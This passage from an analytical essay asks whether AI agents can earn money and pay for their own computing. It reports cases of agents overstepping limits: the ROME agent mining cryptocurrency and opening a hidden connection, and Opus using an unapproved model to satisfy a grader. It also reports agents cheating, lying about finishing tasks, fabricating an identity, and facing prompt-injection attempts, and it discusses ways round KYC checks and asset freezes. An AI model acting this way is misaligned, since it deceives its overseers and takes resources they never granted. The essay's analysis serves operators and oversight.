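| Two weeks after GOAT's launch (Unchained) | GOAT, at about $0.70 each | $1.4 million |
| The same day | All tokens | $9.4 million |

Each one-cent change in the price of GOAT changes the value of the bot's 1.93 million tokens by $19,300. At one point the price fell sharply because somebody noticed a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts and concluded that a human must have written it, although language models can make spelling mistakes too. The price soon recovered, but such volatile holdings are a poor basis for paying a monthly server bill.

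Most of the $9.4 million came from tokens other than GOAT. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the bot's address, where people watching the wallet would see the coin's name. The wallet soon held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worth nothing. The largest holding was SCOOP, a coin that fans launched after finding an outline for it in old conversations between two Claude models. They sent the bot half of all SCOOP tokens, as the outline specified. The value of that share fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million in a single morning.

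In ChainCatcher's podcast transcript *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), Andreessen says that an AI bot's marketing generated all of GOAT's value, then $300 million. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, so buyers hadn't necessarily put in $300 million. Unchained's figures imply that the bot held only about 0.2 percent of about a billion tokens. Ayrey held 1.25 million, nearly two-thirds as many as the bot.

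### Who controlled the posts and the wallet

In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey tells Agnew that he picks among branches of the bot's output, finds the parts that matter and has the model continue from there. According to Lazar, he also chose which posts it would reply to and filtered out racism. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, by contrast, says that Truth Terminal manages its X account without human involvement. Ayrey didn't write the posts, but a person who picks the best of several drafts has a lot of influence over whether an account becomes popular.

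Ayrey also controlled the money. Lazar, writing three months after the grant, says that the bot could act only through Ayrey, and Blockworks says that it still had no power to sign transactions. Andreessen says that the bot imagined it had a Bitcoin wallet before Ayrey gave it one and "granted access", which could be taken to mean that the bot could spend by itself. But he concedes that sending the bot $50,000 was equivalent to sending money to Ayrey.

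The bot's own statements do little to clarify who controlled its wallet. In late October it posted that it had no wallet and would like one. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, asked in reply whether its creator fully controlled the existing wallet, and offered to help set up one the bot could control. The bot answered with a question about "Russell", apparently Armstrong's dog. Traders then bought a memecoin called RUSSELL, and its price rose. Although the bot could move a coin's price with one post, it couldn't have bought any of that coin beforehand without Ayrey's help.

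Truth Terminal also needed Ayrey for ordinary jobs. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* describes an attempt to register a domain name for GOAT. A human had to help with the registration and then fix a fault with the domain provider. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* adds that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any moment. Protos treats the whole story as theatre. It is right that Ayrey was in charge, but it goes too far in calling the story "fake news", because the tokens were real and somebody could sell them.

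The best evidence that Ayrey controlled the wallet is a later sale. The bot had also received a large amount of a memecoin called Fartcoin, and Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that Ayrey sold most of it. Ayrey sold the tokens on the condition that the buyer would hold them "responsibly", according to Jakobson in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*.

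Ayrey has said he plans to give the bot legal authority over its wallet. Orb's blockchain explorer page *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History* lists a multisig account, a wallet that several keys control together, in the name of a "Truth Collective". This can stop any one person from taking the money, but as long as people hold enough of the keys, the bot can't spend anything without them.

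### What the tokens could have been sold for

Ayrey sold the Fartcoin privately to avoid crashing the market. Selling any large memecoin holding carries the same risk, because the quoted price applies only to the next small sale.

Many memecoins trade through an automated pool that holds some of the token and some dollars (or another currency). A common rule is that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after each trade. Suppose the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, so that the quoted price is y/x, and somebody sells n tokens into it. The pool then has x + n tokens, so it must have xy / (x + n) dollars left, and the seller gets the difference, yn / (x + n). If V is the quoted value of the tokens, n × y/x, this becomes

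cash received = V × y / (V + y).

The seller can never get more than the y dollars in the pool, whatever the quoted value. The table applies the formula to Truth Terminal's two main holdings, using invented pool sizes and ignoring fees.

| Dollars in the pool | GOAT quoted at $635,000 | SCOOP quoted at $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $280,000 | $467,000 |
| $2 million | $482,000 | $1.56 million |
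| $7 million | $582,000 | $3.5 million |

The last row is the best case for SCOOP. The bot held half of all the tokens, so the pool could hold at most the other half, plus an equal value in dollars, which would be $7 million at the quoted price. Even then, selling everything at once would bring in only half the quoted value. A realistic pool would be much smaller. New buyers might arrive during a slow sale, but they might also panic if they saw the bot selling, since anyone can watch its wallet.

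GOAT was easier to sell because the bot held only about 0.2 percent of the tokens. Lazar thought that by late October there were enough traders for the bot to get a good part of the quoted value without moving the price, which seems plausible for such a small holding. So Truth Terminal's wallet probably did contain several hundred thousand dollars that somebody could have turned into cash, but most of the $9.4 million could not have been cashed out.

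Anyone valuing the bot's money now would have to find all the wallets that hold it and check whether Ayrey has sold anything else. After the Fartcoin sale, the remaining Fartcoin, then worth more than $7.4 million, moved to a new address. Multiplying today's price of GOAT by 1.93 million also wouldn't give the wallet's present value.

### Whether the money was income

Andreessen's $50,000 was a gift. The tokens are harder to classify. A human celebrity who received $635,000 in tokens after praising a coin would probably call them an endorsement fee, and the bot did endorse GOAT enthusiastically. But most of the value was a speculative gain, because the price rose after the tokens arrived. The people who filled the rest of the wallet with their own coins wanted advertising. The newsletter brainwormsusa says the bot earned its fortune through donations, which is close to the truth if "earned"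 doesn't imply that anyone had agreed to pay the bot for something.

When an agent's spending is limited only by its balance, gifts raise the limit just as earnings do. Suppose an operator gives an agent $100 and lets it spend whatever is in its wallet, and then a stranger sends it $50,000. The agent can now spend 501 times its original budget without having done any work. The break-even condition would miss this agent because it counts only revenue. At the running cost of $24 a day mentioned earlier, the gift would keep the agent running for more than five and a half years.

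Truth Terminal had written that it would pay for its own computing, and its wallet held enough money to do so, but the only purchase Andreessen describes is $1,000 to Ayrey for building a tool that let the bot generate images. Since Ayrey also controlled the wallet, he was in effect paying himself for his own work with money Andreessen had given to his project. Vasileva reports that the remaining Fartcoin might be sold to cover operating expenses. That would count as the bot paying its bills, although a human would still decide when to sell and what to pay for.

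A bot in this position can do without a steady income if somebody sells its tokens at the right time. If Ayrey had sold the GOAT in mid-October 2024 for $482,000, the middle figure in the table, the proceeds would have covered $24 a day for 55 years. If he had kept it and the price had then fallen by 99 percent, the same tokens would have been worth $6,350, enough for less than nine months.

### Automaton's design

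Sigil Wen's Automaton is much closer to a true self-funding agent, at least on paper. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an article on a Portuguese technology site, explains that each Automaton starts with a crypto wallet and has to pay for its servers and processing from it, with no credit card or employer to cover the bills. The agent stops if the wallet reaches zero. To earn money, it can build products, launch websites and sell services. If it makes enough profit, it can create a copy of itself and put money in the copy's wallet.

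The design has four levels of operation, which depend on the balance, so an agent that is running low can cut its costs before it stops. This makes the starting budget an even weaker limit than it looks. Suppose an agent starts with $100 and costs $5 a day at the normal level, $2 a day once it has less than $50, and 50 cents a day once it has less than $10. The lowest level is a full stop. (These figures are invented.)

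| Income per day | Always at $5 a day | With cheaper levels |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Stops after 20 days | Stops after 50 days |
| $1 | Stops after 25 days | Doesn't stop |

If the agent earns nothing, the cheaper levels only make its $100 last longer. If it earns $1 a day, the balance falls to about $10, where the agent's running costs are lower than its income, and stays near there indefinitely, even though $1 is only a fifth of its normal running costs. An agent that uses a cheaper model or wakes up less often will probably also earn less, and if its income at the lowest working level falls below 50 cents a day, it eventually stops. An operator working out whether an agent like this can break even should therefore use its minimum running cost instead of its usual one.

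Automaton also has written rules against earning money dishonestly. An agent reads them along with a warning that it will stop if it doesn't get money, so the rules matter most when the agent's balance is lowest.

### Automaton's results

Pplware repeats Wen's claim that the Automaton earns its existence and describes how it could make money, but gives no revenue or cost figures and names no customers. No published account seems to show that an Automaton has covered its own costs for even a month.

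Anyone can see the payments in and out of an Automaton's crypto wallet, which should make it easier to check than an ordinary business, but the payments alone don't show whether it makes a profit. Suppose a wallet receives $1,000 in a month and pays out $600. The agent looks profitable, but if $900 of the $1,000 came from its developer, it earned only $100 and lost $500. The developer could also make the money look like a sale by sending it from an unfamiliar address, or pay for some of the model calls with a credit card, which wouldn't show up on the blockchain.

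Copies make this harder. If a parent earns $300 and sends $100 of it to a copy, the two wallets together show $400 coming in, although customers paid only $300. The number of copies doesn't show much either. Anybody with $10,000 can start a hundred agents with $100 each, and if they cost $5 a day, most will still be running two weeks later even if none finds a customer.

A convincing record would list every instance that Wen or his users started, including those that stopped, and separate customers' payments from owners' deposits. It would also include evidence of what the customers bought. A developer whose agents were making money could produce this without much difficulty and would have a good reason to publish it. The lack of such a record is therefore some evidence that the agents weren't profitable, at least early on, though it doesn't rule out that a few were.

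### Agents that issue their own tokens

Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, combined parts of both cases. Its agents were supposed to launch their own memecoins and pay for their servers with the proceeds. Those that raised enough could produce new agents, and those that failed would shut down.

An agent can raise money much faster by selling tokens than by selling work, but the money is more like a founder's fundraising than a business's revenue, because the agent sells its tokens once and then needs new buyers. Copying makes this problem worse. If an agent raises $10,000 from its token and creates ten others that each have to do the same, buyers must put up $100,000 for the second generation and $1 million for the third. The agents' tokens also compete with many others. Andreessen said in October 2024 that people were already creating thousands of new memecoins every day.

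Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* is more hopeful. It suggests that memecoins could help with AI's revenue problem, because AI attracts plenty of attention but too little money, and memecoins turn attention into money. They did so for Truth Terminal, but it also had an amusing personality, a billionaire who talked to it in public, and the novelty of being first, which another agent can't get by copying its code.

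Some of the agents in this market may also be less autonomous than they look. Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* says that humans ran everything at ai16z, a crypto fund that people believed was run by AI. A fund has a reason to exaggerate its AI's role, because claiming that an AI is in charge can attract buyers.

### Who could take the money

Truth Terminal's lack of control over its wallet also protected the money. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money by writing posts containing instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the bot could send money only through Ayrey, who presumably wouldn't obey a stranger's post.

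An agent with its own keys would have no such protection. Suppose 200 people a day try to trick it and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of emptying the wallet. The agent then has about a 0.2 percent chance of losing everything each day, and a slightly better than even chance of losing it within a year. Unlike the risk of going broke through bad luck, this risk doesn't shrink as the balance grows. It probably grows too, because a larger balance attracts more attempts, especially if the agent becomes famous for being rich.

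Thieves can also profit from an agent's audience without touching its wallet. Ayrey said he lost access to his own X account on 28 October 2024, and a hacker used it to promote a scam that took in $400,000. Protos notes that some people doubted he had lost access. According to Protos, a hacker also apparently took over the GOAT website and used it to steal from people the bot's marketing had attracted.

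An operator could reduce the danger by holding the keys, as Ayrey did, or by requiring a second signature for large payments. Either measure would also stop the agent from spending a windfall freely. Truth Terminal attracted far more money than it needed to run, but it still needed Ayrey's approval to spend any. Its case therefore better supports the view that other controls still limit an agent than the view that income makes an agent independent.

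The case shows how quickly a budget set only by an agent's balance can stop limiting its spending. The bot's holding reached $635,000 less than a week after GOAT was created, too soon for an operator who reviewed an agent's accounts once a month to notice in time. If the bot had held its own keys, a weekly limit on gross spending from its wallet would still have applied.

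## Fraud, theft, and what agents do when a budget runs out

An agent that steals doesn't need customers or good reviews, so it avoids most of the problems that kept agents in the business tests from making money. Some kinds of theft also suit agents' strengths. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the group's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, agents did best at work where progress is easy to check, such as finding flaws in software. They were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. They should therefore be better at finding something to steal than at avoiding getting caught.

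The best evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. A flaw in the program may let somebody take the money directly. Researchers can measure how much an attack would take by running it on a private copy of the blockchain, where nobody loses anything.

### Thefts from contracts with known flaws

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research training programme MATS, tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The models produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts, and these attacks were worth $550.1 million in simulated money. But the models' training data may have included accounts of some of the thefts. On contracts robbed after that data ended, the best attacks by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were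 worth $4.6 million.

Two flaws account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. That leaves about $370,000 for the other 17 contracts the models robbed, or roughly $22,000 each. Opus took $3.5 million using one flaw, while GPT-5 took $1.12 million using the same flaw. Opus took more because it also looked for other places where the flaw exposed money. An agent's income from this kind of theft would depend mostly on whether it found one of the few very valuable flaws.

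*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, reports an even larger figure. Its top agent, which used GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit over 200 past cases at a cost of $2.39 per case. The runs cost about $478 in total, so the agent made about $120,000 in simulated profit for each dollar spent running it.

An agent looking for income couldn't expect anything like this return, because the researchers tested agents only on contracts that attackers had already robbed. On a real blockchain, an agent would first have to find the few contracts worth attacking among a huge number of others. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites the conclusion of another test, EVMBench, that finding flaws limits agents more than repairing or exploiting them does.

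### A search that made $218

Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that included the cost of searching. In October 2025, they had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. They limited the pool to one blockchain and one type of token, and left out contracts with less than $1,000 available to trade. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's model calls cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

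GPT-5 took in $1.06 for each dollar it spent, compared with about 41 cents for Fable's businesses in the Andon Labs test. This is some evidence that theft is easier than honest work for an agent, but GPT-5's profit margin was very thin, and it would have lost money if it had missed either flaw.

An agent also can't repeat the same search every week, because the 2,849 contracts were all that qualified from six months of launches, or about 475 a month. If an agent had checked them as they appeared and found flaws at the same rate, it would have spent about $579 a month on model calls and taken about $616. That leaves $36 a month, or about $1.20 a day, which wouldn't cover the €3.27 daily server rent in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation.

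Better timing could have changed this result. The more valuable flaw exposed nearly $19,000 at its peak in June, but only about $2,500 in October. An agent that found it at the peak, with the same costs, would have made around $90 a day over the six months. But it probably would have needed to check contracts more than once, which costs more.

The cost of searching for flaws matters almost as much. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 22 percent with each generation of Claude models. If the cost of the whole search fell by that much, the profit would rise from $218 to about $983. The models in this test are more than a year old, so a current model would probably find more flaws. But defenders can use the same models to check their contracts before launch.

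Other people were already looking for these flaws, so a slower agent would have got nothing from either. An anonymous volunteer recovered the money exposed by the first flaw and returned it to its owners. A real attacker took about $1,000 through the second, four days after the agent found it.

A small starting budget would still limit most agents that tried this. With $100, an agent could examine about 82 contracts at GPT-5's average cost of $1.22 and would have about a 6 percent chance of finding either flaw. The simulated agents also started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, so the test doesn't show whether an agent with almost no money could have carried out the attacks. But an agent that succeeded would take an average of $1,847 in a single payment, more than 18 times its starting budget.

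### Who chose the target and who got the money

Real thefts show that criminals can collect large sums, but not that agents can fund themselves this way.

In March 2026, a researcher's dashboard for running agents exposed a key to METR's account for publicly available AI models, and outsiders stole it (METR, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the thieves used the key for three weeks. The $600,000 is what the credits would have cost a paying customer, but the models' developer had given them to METR for free. The thieves were not agents from METR's own tests.

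That comes to about $28,600 a day, enough to run about 5,700 agents at $5 a day each. Stolen credits are useful to anyone running agents because they don't have to be sold first. A limit on an agent's payments can't stop it from using stolen credits, since the agent doesn't pay for anything.

Agents can also be victims of fraud. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels mention that an attacker tricked AIxbt, a popular agent with its own cryptocurrency, into sending $100,000.

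| Case | Who chose the target | Who got the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts robbed after the models' training | Researchers | Nobody | $4.6 million, simulated |
| 200 past thefts | Researchers | Nobody | $57.4 million, simulated |
| 2,849 new contracts | Researchers chose the pool, and agents found the flaws | Nobody | $3,694, simulated |
| METR's model credits | Outside attackers | Outside attackers | About $600,000 in credits, received |
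| AIxbt's cryptocurrency | An outside attacker | The attacker | $100,000, received |
| Bills for work not done, in the Bottleneck Labs test | The agent | Nobody | Demanded, then cancelled |

The false bills are the only case in the table where an agent picked real people to take money from, and it didn't get any.

Extortion figures need the same care, because victims may pay only part of what is demanded, or nothing. If a criminal uses an agent to demand $50,000 from each of 20 companies, and one company pays half, the demands total $1 million but the income is $25,000. If the criminal holds the account, the agent can't spend that money unless the criminal gives it a bigger budget, as any owner of a profitable agent can.

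So theft probably offers an agent a better chance of a large payment than honest work does, but neither looks like a dependable source of income yet. The evidence is strongest that agents can find flaws, and weakest that they can choose real victims and collect the money without human help.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Nobody seems to have asked ROME, a coding agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained, to make money. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain.

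The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder. But the alerts kept coming back over several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. According to the team, it diverted graphics processors from training to mining and, in another instance, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. Neither action was part of the task instructions or necessary to complete the tasks.

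The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The phrase is ambiguous, because "instrumental" suggests that the agent mined to achieve something else, while "side effects" suggests that training produced the behaviour without the agent aiming at anything. The logs are good evidence of what the agent did, but its reasons are unclear because the team doesn't quote its reasoning or explain how cryptocurrency would have helped with its tasks.

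It isn't clear which model did the mining. The team says the behaviour emerged during reinforcement learning, but also that it appeared while they were collecting example runs for training data. Other models, including Claude, generated some of ROME's training examples.

A later post on X, presented as Alibaba's response, gave a much tamer account. It said a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use had simulated a miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated test environment. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes repeated alerts and a connection to an outside machine, so the two accounts may concern different incidents. The text of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* is also more cautious than its headline, saying the agent was "attempting" to mine. Axios got no immediate reply from the team or Alibaba.

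The team reports no earnings and doesn't name a wallet, a coin or an amount. ROME is therefore a case of an agent using computing resources without permission, but not of one making money.

Mining can still benefit an agent when the coins are worth less than the computing used to mine them. Suppose a processor costs the operator $2 an hour and mines 20 cents' worth of coins in that time. Renting the processor to mine would lose money, but an agent that doesn't pay the rent gains 20 cents an hour. A gross spending limit wouldn't stop this because the agent never makes a payment. A quota on processor time would, provided it counts everything the agent runs and not just its assigned jobs.

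### An account with no credits left

A case from METR's Frontier Risk Report is closer to what happens when an ordinary budget runs out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a task required Claude Opus 4.6 to use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an account that the testers supplied, but the account had run out of credits. Opus recognised that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scoring program checked only the answers. It then searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

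Opus didn't earn, steal or spend any money here. Neither a $10 budget nor a $100 one would have prevented the substitution, because the replacement was free. A list of approved services would have prevented it, if software outside the agent enforced the list. In ordinary work, an agent that made the same substitution might send a company's customer records to a stranger's server.

80,000 Hours concludes that compute limits are the main reason a model might currently start a "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), because extra compute would help it finish its task and get a good score. This is plausible, but using a free model for one task is a much smaller step than setting up a hidden group of agents. METR says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. It also says that, outside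 artificial scenarios, it doesn't know of any agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Agents that overstep limits to finish a task can still be bad at earning money. 80,000 Hours also describes a test in which Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs.

### Agents told to earn money or die

In September 2026, Paras Chopra tested what agents do when their survival depends on money (*Asking agents to make money to survive*). Chopra told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and warned them that they would die if they ran out of tokens. An agent would get another million tokens for every $100 it deposited in a Bitcoin wallet. Another AI model simulated everything the agents dealt with, including websites, email and the wallet, so they couldn't harm anyone.

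Chopra told one agent that it had 10,000 tokens left, worth $1 at the offered exchange rate, and told the other that it had a million, worth $100.

The agent with 10,000 tokens tracked its token use, combined several actions into one to save tokens, and gave up on plans that would exceed its budget. It also kept reminding itself to stay within the law. With 418 tokens left, it wrote that it would "rather die honest" than get rich by breaking verification systems.

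Neither agent earned anything, but the one with a million tokens tried many more ways to. When a freelancing site asked for its real identity, it made up a name, birth date, address and phone number. It also claimed work experience it didn't have when applying for a $120 job. It submitted five pieces of work for a possible $10 tip, but nobody had approved them when the run reached its 50-turn limit.

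Two runs can't show that having more money made an agent less honest, and it would be surprising if it did. If each agent had a 50 percent chance of lying regardless of its budget, there would be a 25 percent chance that only the richer one lied. The richer agent also had more opportunities to lie, because it lasted long enough to fill in the forms.

Both agents also decided early that their world was probably simulated. Telling an agent in another run that it was not in a simulation, as Chopra did, only made it more suspicious. An agent that thinks no real person is reading its application may lie more readily than it would on a real website, or it may behave better because it suspects that somebody is testing it.

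The offered rate of $100 for a million tokens was also more than 30 times the price of Gemini 4 Argon in the *TreasuryQA Bench* test, which was less than $3 per million input tokens. A real agent could survive on much less income, which might make it easier to live on honest work.

### What might explain this behaviour

One explanation is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and an empty account makes that harder. This fits the exhausted-credits case well, since Opus took only what it needed to finish and considered how the scoring worked. It fits ROME less well, because mining cryptocurrency didn't help with its tasks. However, if training rewarded only the final answer, an agent that solved a task and also mined would still get the full reward, so training would not discourage the mining.

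A simple model shows why this is hard to train away. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a finished task and r for honestly reporting that its budget ran out. If it uses resources it wasn't given, it always finishes, but the trainers catch it with probability g and give it a penalty P instead of the reward. Breaking the limit then pays better on average when

(1 − g) − gP > r.

If the trainers catch one case in ten and give nothing for an honest report, the penalty has to be more than nine times the reward for finishing for honesty to have the higher expected reward. If an honest report earns half the reward for finishing, a penalty of more than four times the full reward is enough. If the trainers catch half of the cases, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the reward for finishing, even if honest reports earn nothing.

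An operator usually can't retrain the model, but can make stopping an acceptable result. The instructions could tell the agent to report unfinished work when its money runs out, and the operator could reserve $5 of a $100 budget to pay for that report. A very tight budget may backfire, because it can make an ordinary task impossible. 80,000 Hours says that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples. An operator whose agent claims to have finished just as its budget ran out should check the work carefully.

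Instructions that make an agent's survival depend on money are a different cause, and an operator can easily remove them. Neither the ROME team nor METR's testers seem to have given such instructions, so this can't explain their cases. It may explain some of what happened in Chopra's simulation, but his agents also had orders to use any means necessary, and he didn't run a comparison without those instructions about survival. Even so, an operator gains little by warning an agent that it will stop at a zero balance, as Automaton's developers do, because the software can stop the agent without the warning.

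The most worrying explanation is that agents develop a general drive to acquire resources. Marino and Juels point out that money makes nearly any goal easier to reach, so an agent may learn to seek it whatever its task. They also expect cryptocurrency to become a frequent target of reward hacking, in which an agent gets its reward through a shortcut its developers didn't intend.

ROME is the best candidate for such a drive, because its mining had no obvious connection to its tasks. But it is weak evidence, because we have neither the agent's reasoning nor any record of what happened to the coins. A better test would give agents easy tasks, more than enough money, and a chance to take extra computing power without permission. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to take the extra computing power, while an agent with a general drive for resources should take it at least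 some of the time.

The difference matters most to an operator deciding whether to top up a budget. If an agent breaks limits only to finish its work, another $20 may remove the reason to do so. If it seeks resources in general, the $20 gives it more to work with, and it will still seek more. The operator would then need to limit everything the agent can reach, including processors and saved passwords, and should close its accounts after each job.

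## Whether an agent can keep its earnings and turn them into computing

An agent that has earned $100 can't run on it yet. It first has to receive the money, keep control of it, get past any identity check, buy model calls or a server, and keep its access to what it bought. Someone else can usually see or stop the agent at each step.

| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the payment | The customer and the payment company, or anyone who looks at the blockchain | The marketplace, the card company or the company that relays the payment |
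| Keeping the money | The bank or exchange, or anyone who looks at the blockchain | The bank or exchange, the token's issuer, a court, or whoever controls the machine that holds the key |
| Passing an identity check | The provider | The provider |
| Buying computing | The seller | The seller, or any company that handles the payment |
| Keeping access | The host and the model provider | The host and the model provider |

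The table leaves out the operator, who can see and stop all five steps if the agent does everything through the operator's accounts, but may not see any of them if the agent has its own wallet and buys from strangers.

### Getting paid

A freelance marketplace pays an agent's income into an account that a person or company opened, usually after holding the money for a while in case the client complains. If an agent earns $10 a day and the marketplace holds each payment for 14 days, there is always about $140 that the agent has earned but can't spend. A ban would end future work and put that $140 at risk.

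Card payments work for a $200 job but not for selling tiny services to other software. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe charges a standard US rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. That comes to $6.10 on a $200 job, but on a five-cent sale the fee is more than six times the price. Card payments also commonly take one to three business days to arrive.

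Coinbase developed x402 for these very small sales. An agent asks a web server for a search result, an answer from a model or something similar. The server replies with a price and the long-neglected web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment in a dollar-pegged token, usually USDC, and sends the request again. A company called a facilitator checks the payment, puts it on the blockchain and covers the network fee, and the server delivers. According to Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026), an Italian news report, the buyer needs no registration or access key because the payment serves as the credential. The Linux Foundation has managed x402 since April 2026, with members including Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Circle.

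The agent's signature fixes the recipient and the amount, so a facilitator can't redirect a payment, but it can refuse to pass one on. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, and found that one dominates. If the largest facilitator refused an agent's payment, the agent could try any of the other 29 that the seller accepted.

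### Who owns what an agent earns

The law generally treats software as a tool, not as a person who can own property or make contracts. An agent's income therefore belongs to someone else, normally the operator or whoever agreed to the terms of the account that received it. In law, a customer who pays an agent $200 for a logo has bought it from that person or company.

This is easy to apply while the agent has a known operator. It's much harder if an anonymous developer released the agent as an experiment and never looked at its wallet again. Holding the wallet's secret key doesn't prove ownership of the money, because somebody who copies the key can move the money without having any right to it.

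A person could form a company or trust to hold the wallet and let the agent decide how to spend the money. Ayrey has said he plans something like this for Truth Terminal. The arrangement would make ordinary business easier, since a company can rent a server in its own name. It would also give a court someone to send an order to.

An operator who owns an agent's income is probably also responsible for the problems the agent causes. Dune, a blockchain data company, relays a warning from the investment firm Electric Capital that liability is unclear when an autonomous agent overspends, gets hacked or causes damage. But an operator who has collected the agent's profits would find it hard to argue that nobody is responsible for its debts, so a careful operator has a reason to keep track of every wallet the agent opens.

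Unlike legitimate earnings, money that an agent steals doesn't normally become the operator's property. If an agent takes $1,847 from a faulty smart contract and sends it to the operator's account, the victims can still try to recover it from the operator. The rule that credits all income from a group of agents to the operator therefore needs some check on where the income came from.

### Freezing and seizing an agent's money

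Freezing money leaves it in place but stops its holder from moving it. A bank or exchange freezes money by locking the account. The issuer of a dollar-pegged token can freeze it by adding the wallet's address to a list that the token's program checks before each transfer. The agent keeps its key and can still look up its balance, but it can't send the frozen tokens to anyone.

Almost all the money that moves through x402 is in a token like this. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, found that USDC made up 99.6 percent of the value of x402 payments on three blockchains. So Circle could cut off nearly any agent that pays this way, although it would normally want a legal reason and would have to know which address to block.

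An agent could keep its savings in Bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. But Hodge reports that nearly every listed x402 seller asks for USDC, so the agent would have to convert some Bitcoin whenever it bought something. A 1 percent conversion fee would add about five cents to a $5 daily bill. A 30 percent fall in Bitcoin's price would cost much more. An agent with $100 in Bitcoin would lose $30, or six days of running costs.

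If a company holds an agent's money, a court can seize it by ordering the company to hand it over. If the agent keeps the money in a self-custodial wallet, the authorities need the wallet's secret key. A human can write a key on paper and hide it, but an agent's software has to be able to use the key. The key is therefore usually on the agent's server, where whoever controls the machine can copy it. Some processors encrypt a program's memory to prevent such copying. An agent could also divide its key among several machines, but it would lose the money if it lost too many of them.

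Thieves can also copy a badly protected key. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problems that developers had reported in software for agents that use blockchains, and missing security controls were the most common. Project maintainers responded substantively to only a little over half of the problems.

Before anyone can freeze or seize an agent's money, someone has to notice it and connect it to the agent. Anyone can look up a payment on a public blockchain, but the record shows addresses rather than names. Owners can list their agents' addresses in public registries, but Hodge notes that this is voluntary and most participants don't do it. The usual checks don't suit these payments either, because each payment is too small to trigger a check for large amounts, and agents pay so often that a check for frequent payments would flag nearly all of them.

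### What an identity check costs

Webeconomia lists five steps for buying from an ordinary provider of online services: opening an account, passing an identity check, buying credits or a subscription, managing an access key, and paying. An agent can do most of these steps by itself. The identity check, often called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, is harder because it requires a person's or company's documents.

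If a person sets up the account in advance, the agent may never face a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Such checks are therefore much better at stopping an agent that nobody is helping than one whose owner set it up and then left it to run on its own.

An agent with no helper could pay a stranger to open an account for it, which would usually break the provider's rules. The identity check is then an extra cost. If an account costs I dollars to get and lasts L days before the provider closes it, an agent with income of r dollars a day and running costs of c dollars a day breaks even when

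r ≥ c + I / L.

An account that costs $50 and lasts 100 days adds 50 cents a day to an agent's costs. If the provider closes such accounts after ten days, the added cost rises to $5 a day, which doubles the cost of an agent that otherwise takes $5 a day to run. So a provider that can't keep these agents out could still make them unprofitable by finding them quickly. The stranger is also a risk to the agent, because the provider treats the stranger as its customer, who can use any credit left on the account.

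An agent can buy computing without an account if it finds a seller that accepts x402 payments. But a seller that resells calls to a large company's model needs its own account with that company, so the agent avoids the identity check only because the reseller passed one. If the company closes the reseller's account over one customer's behaviour, every agent that buys there loses its supply on the same day.

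Resellers also add a markup. A markup of 25 percent would raise a $4 daily bill to $5, so an agent that earns $4 a day would no longer break even.

### Why the x402 counts disagree

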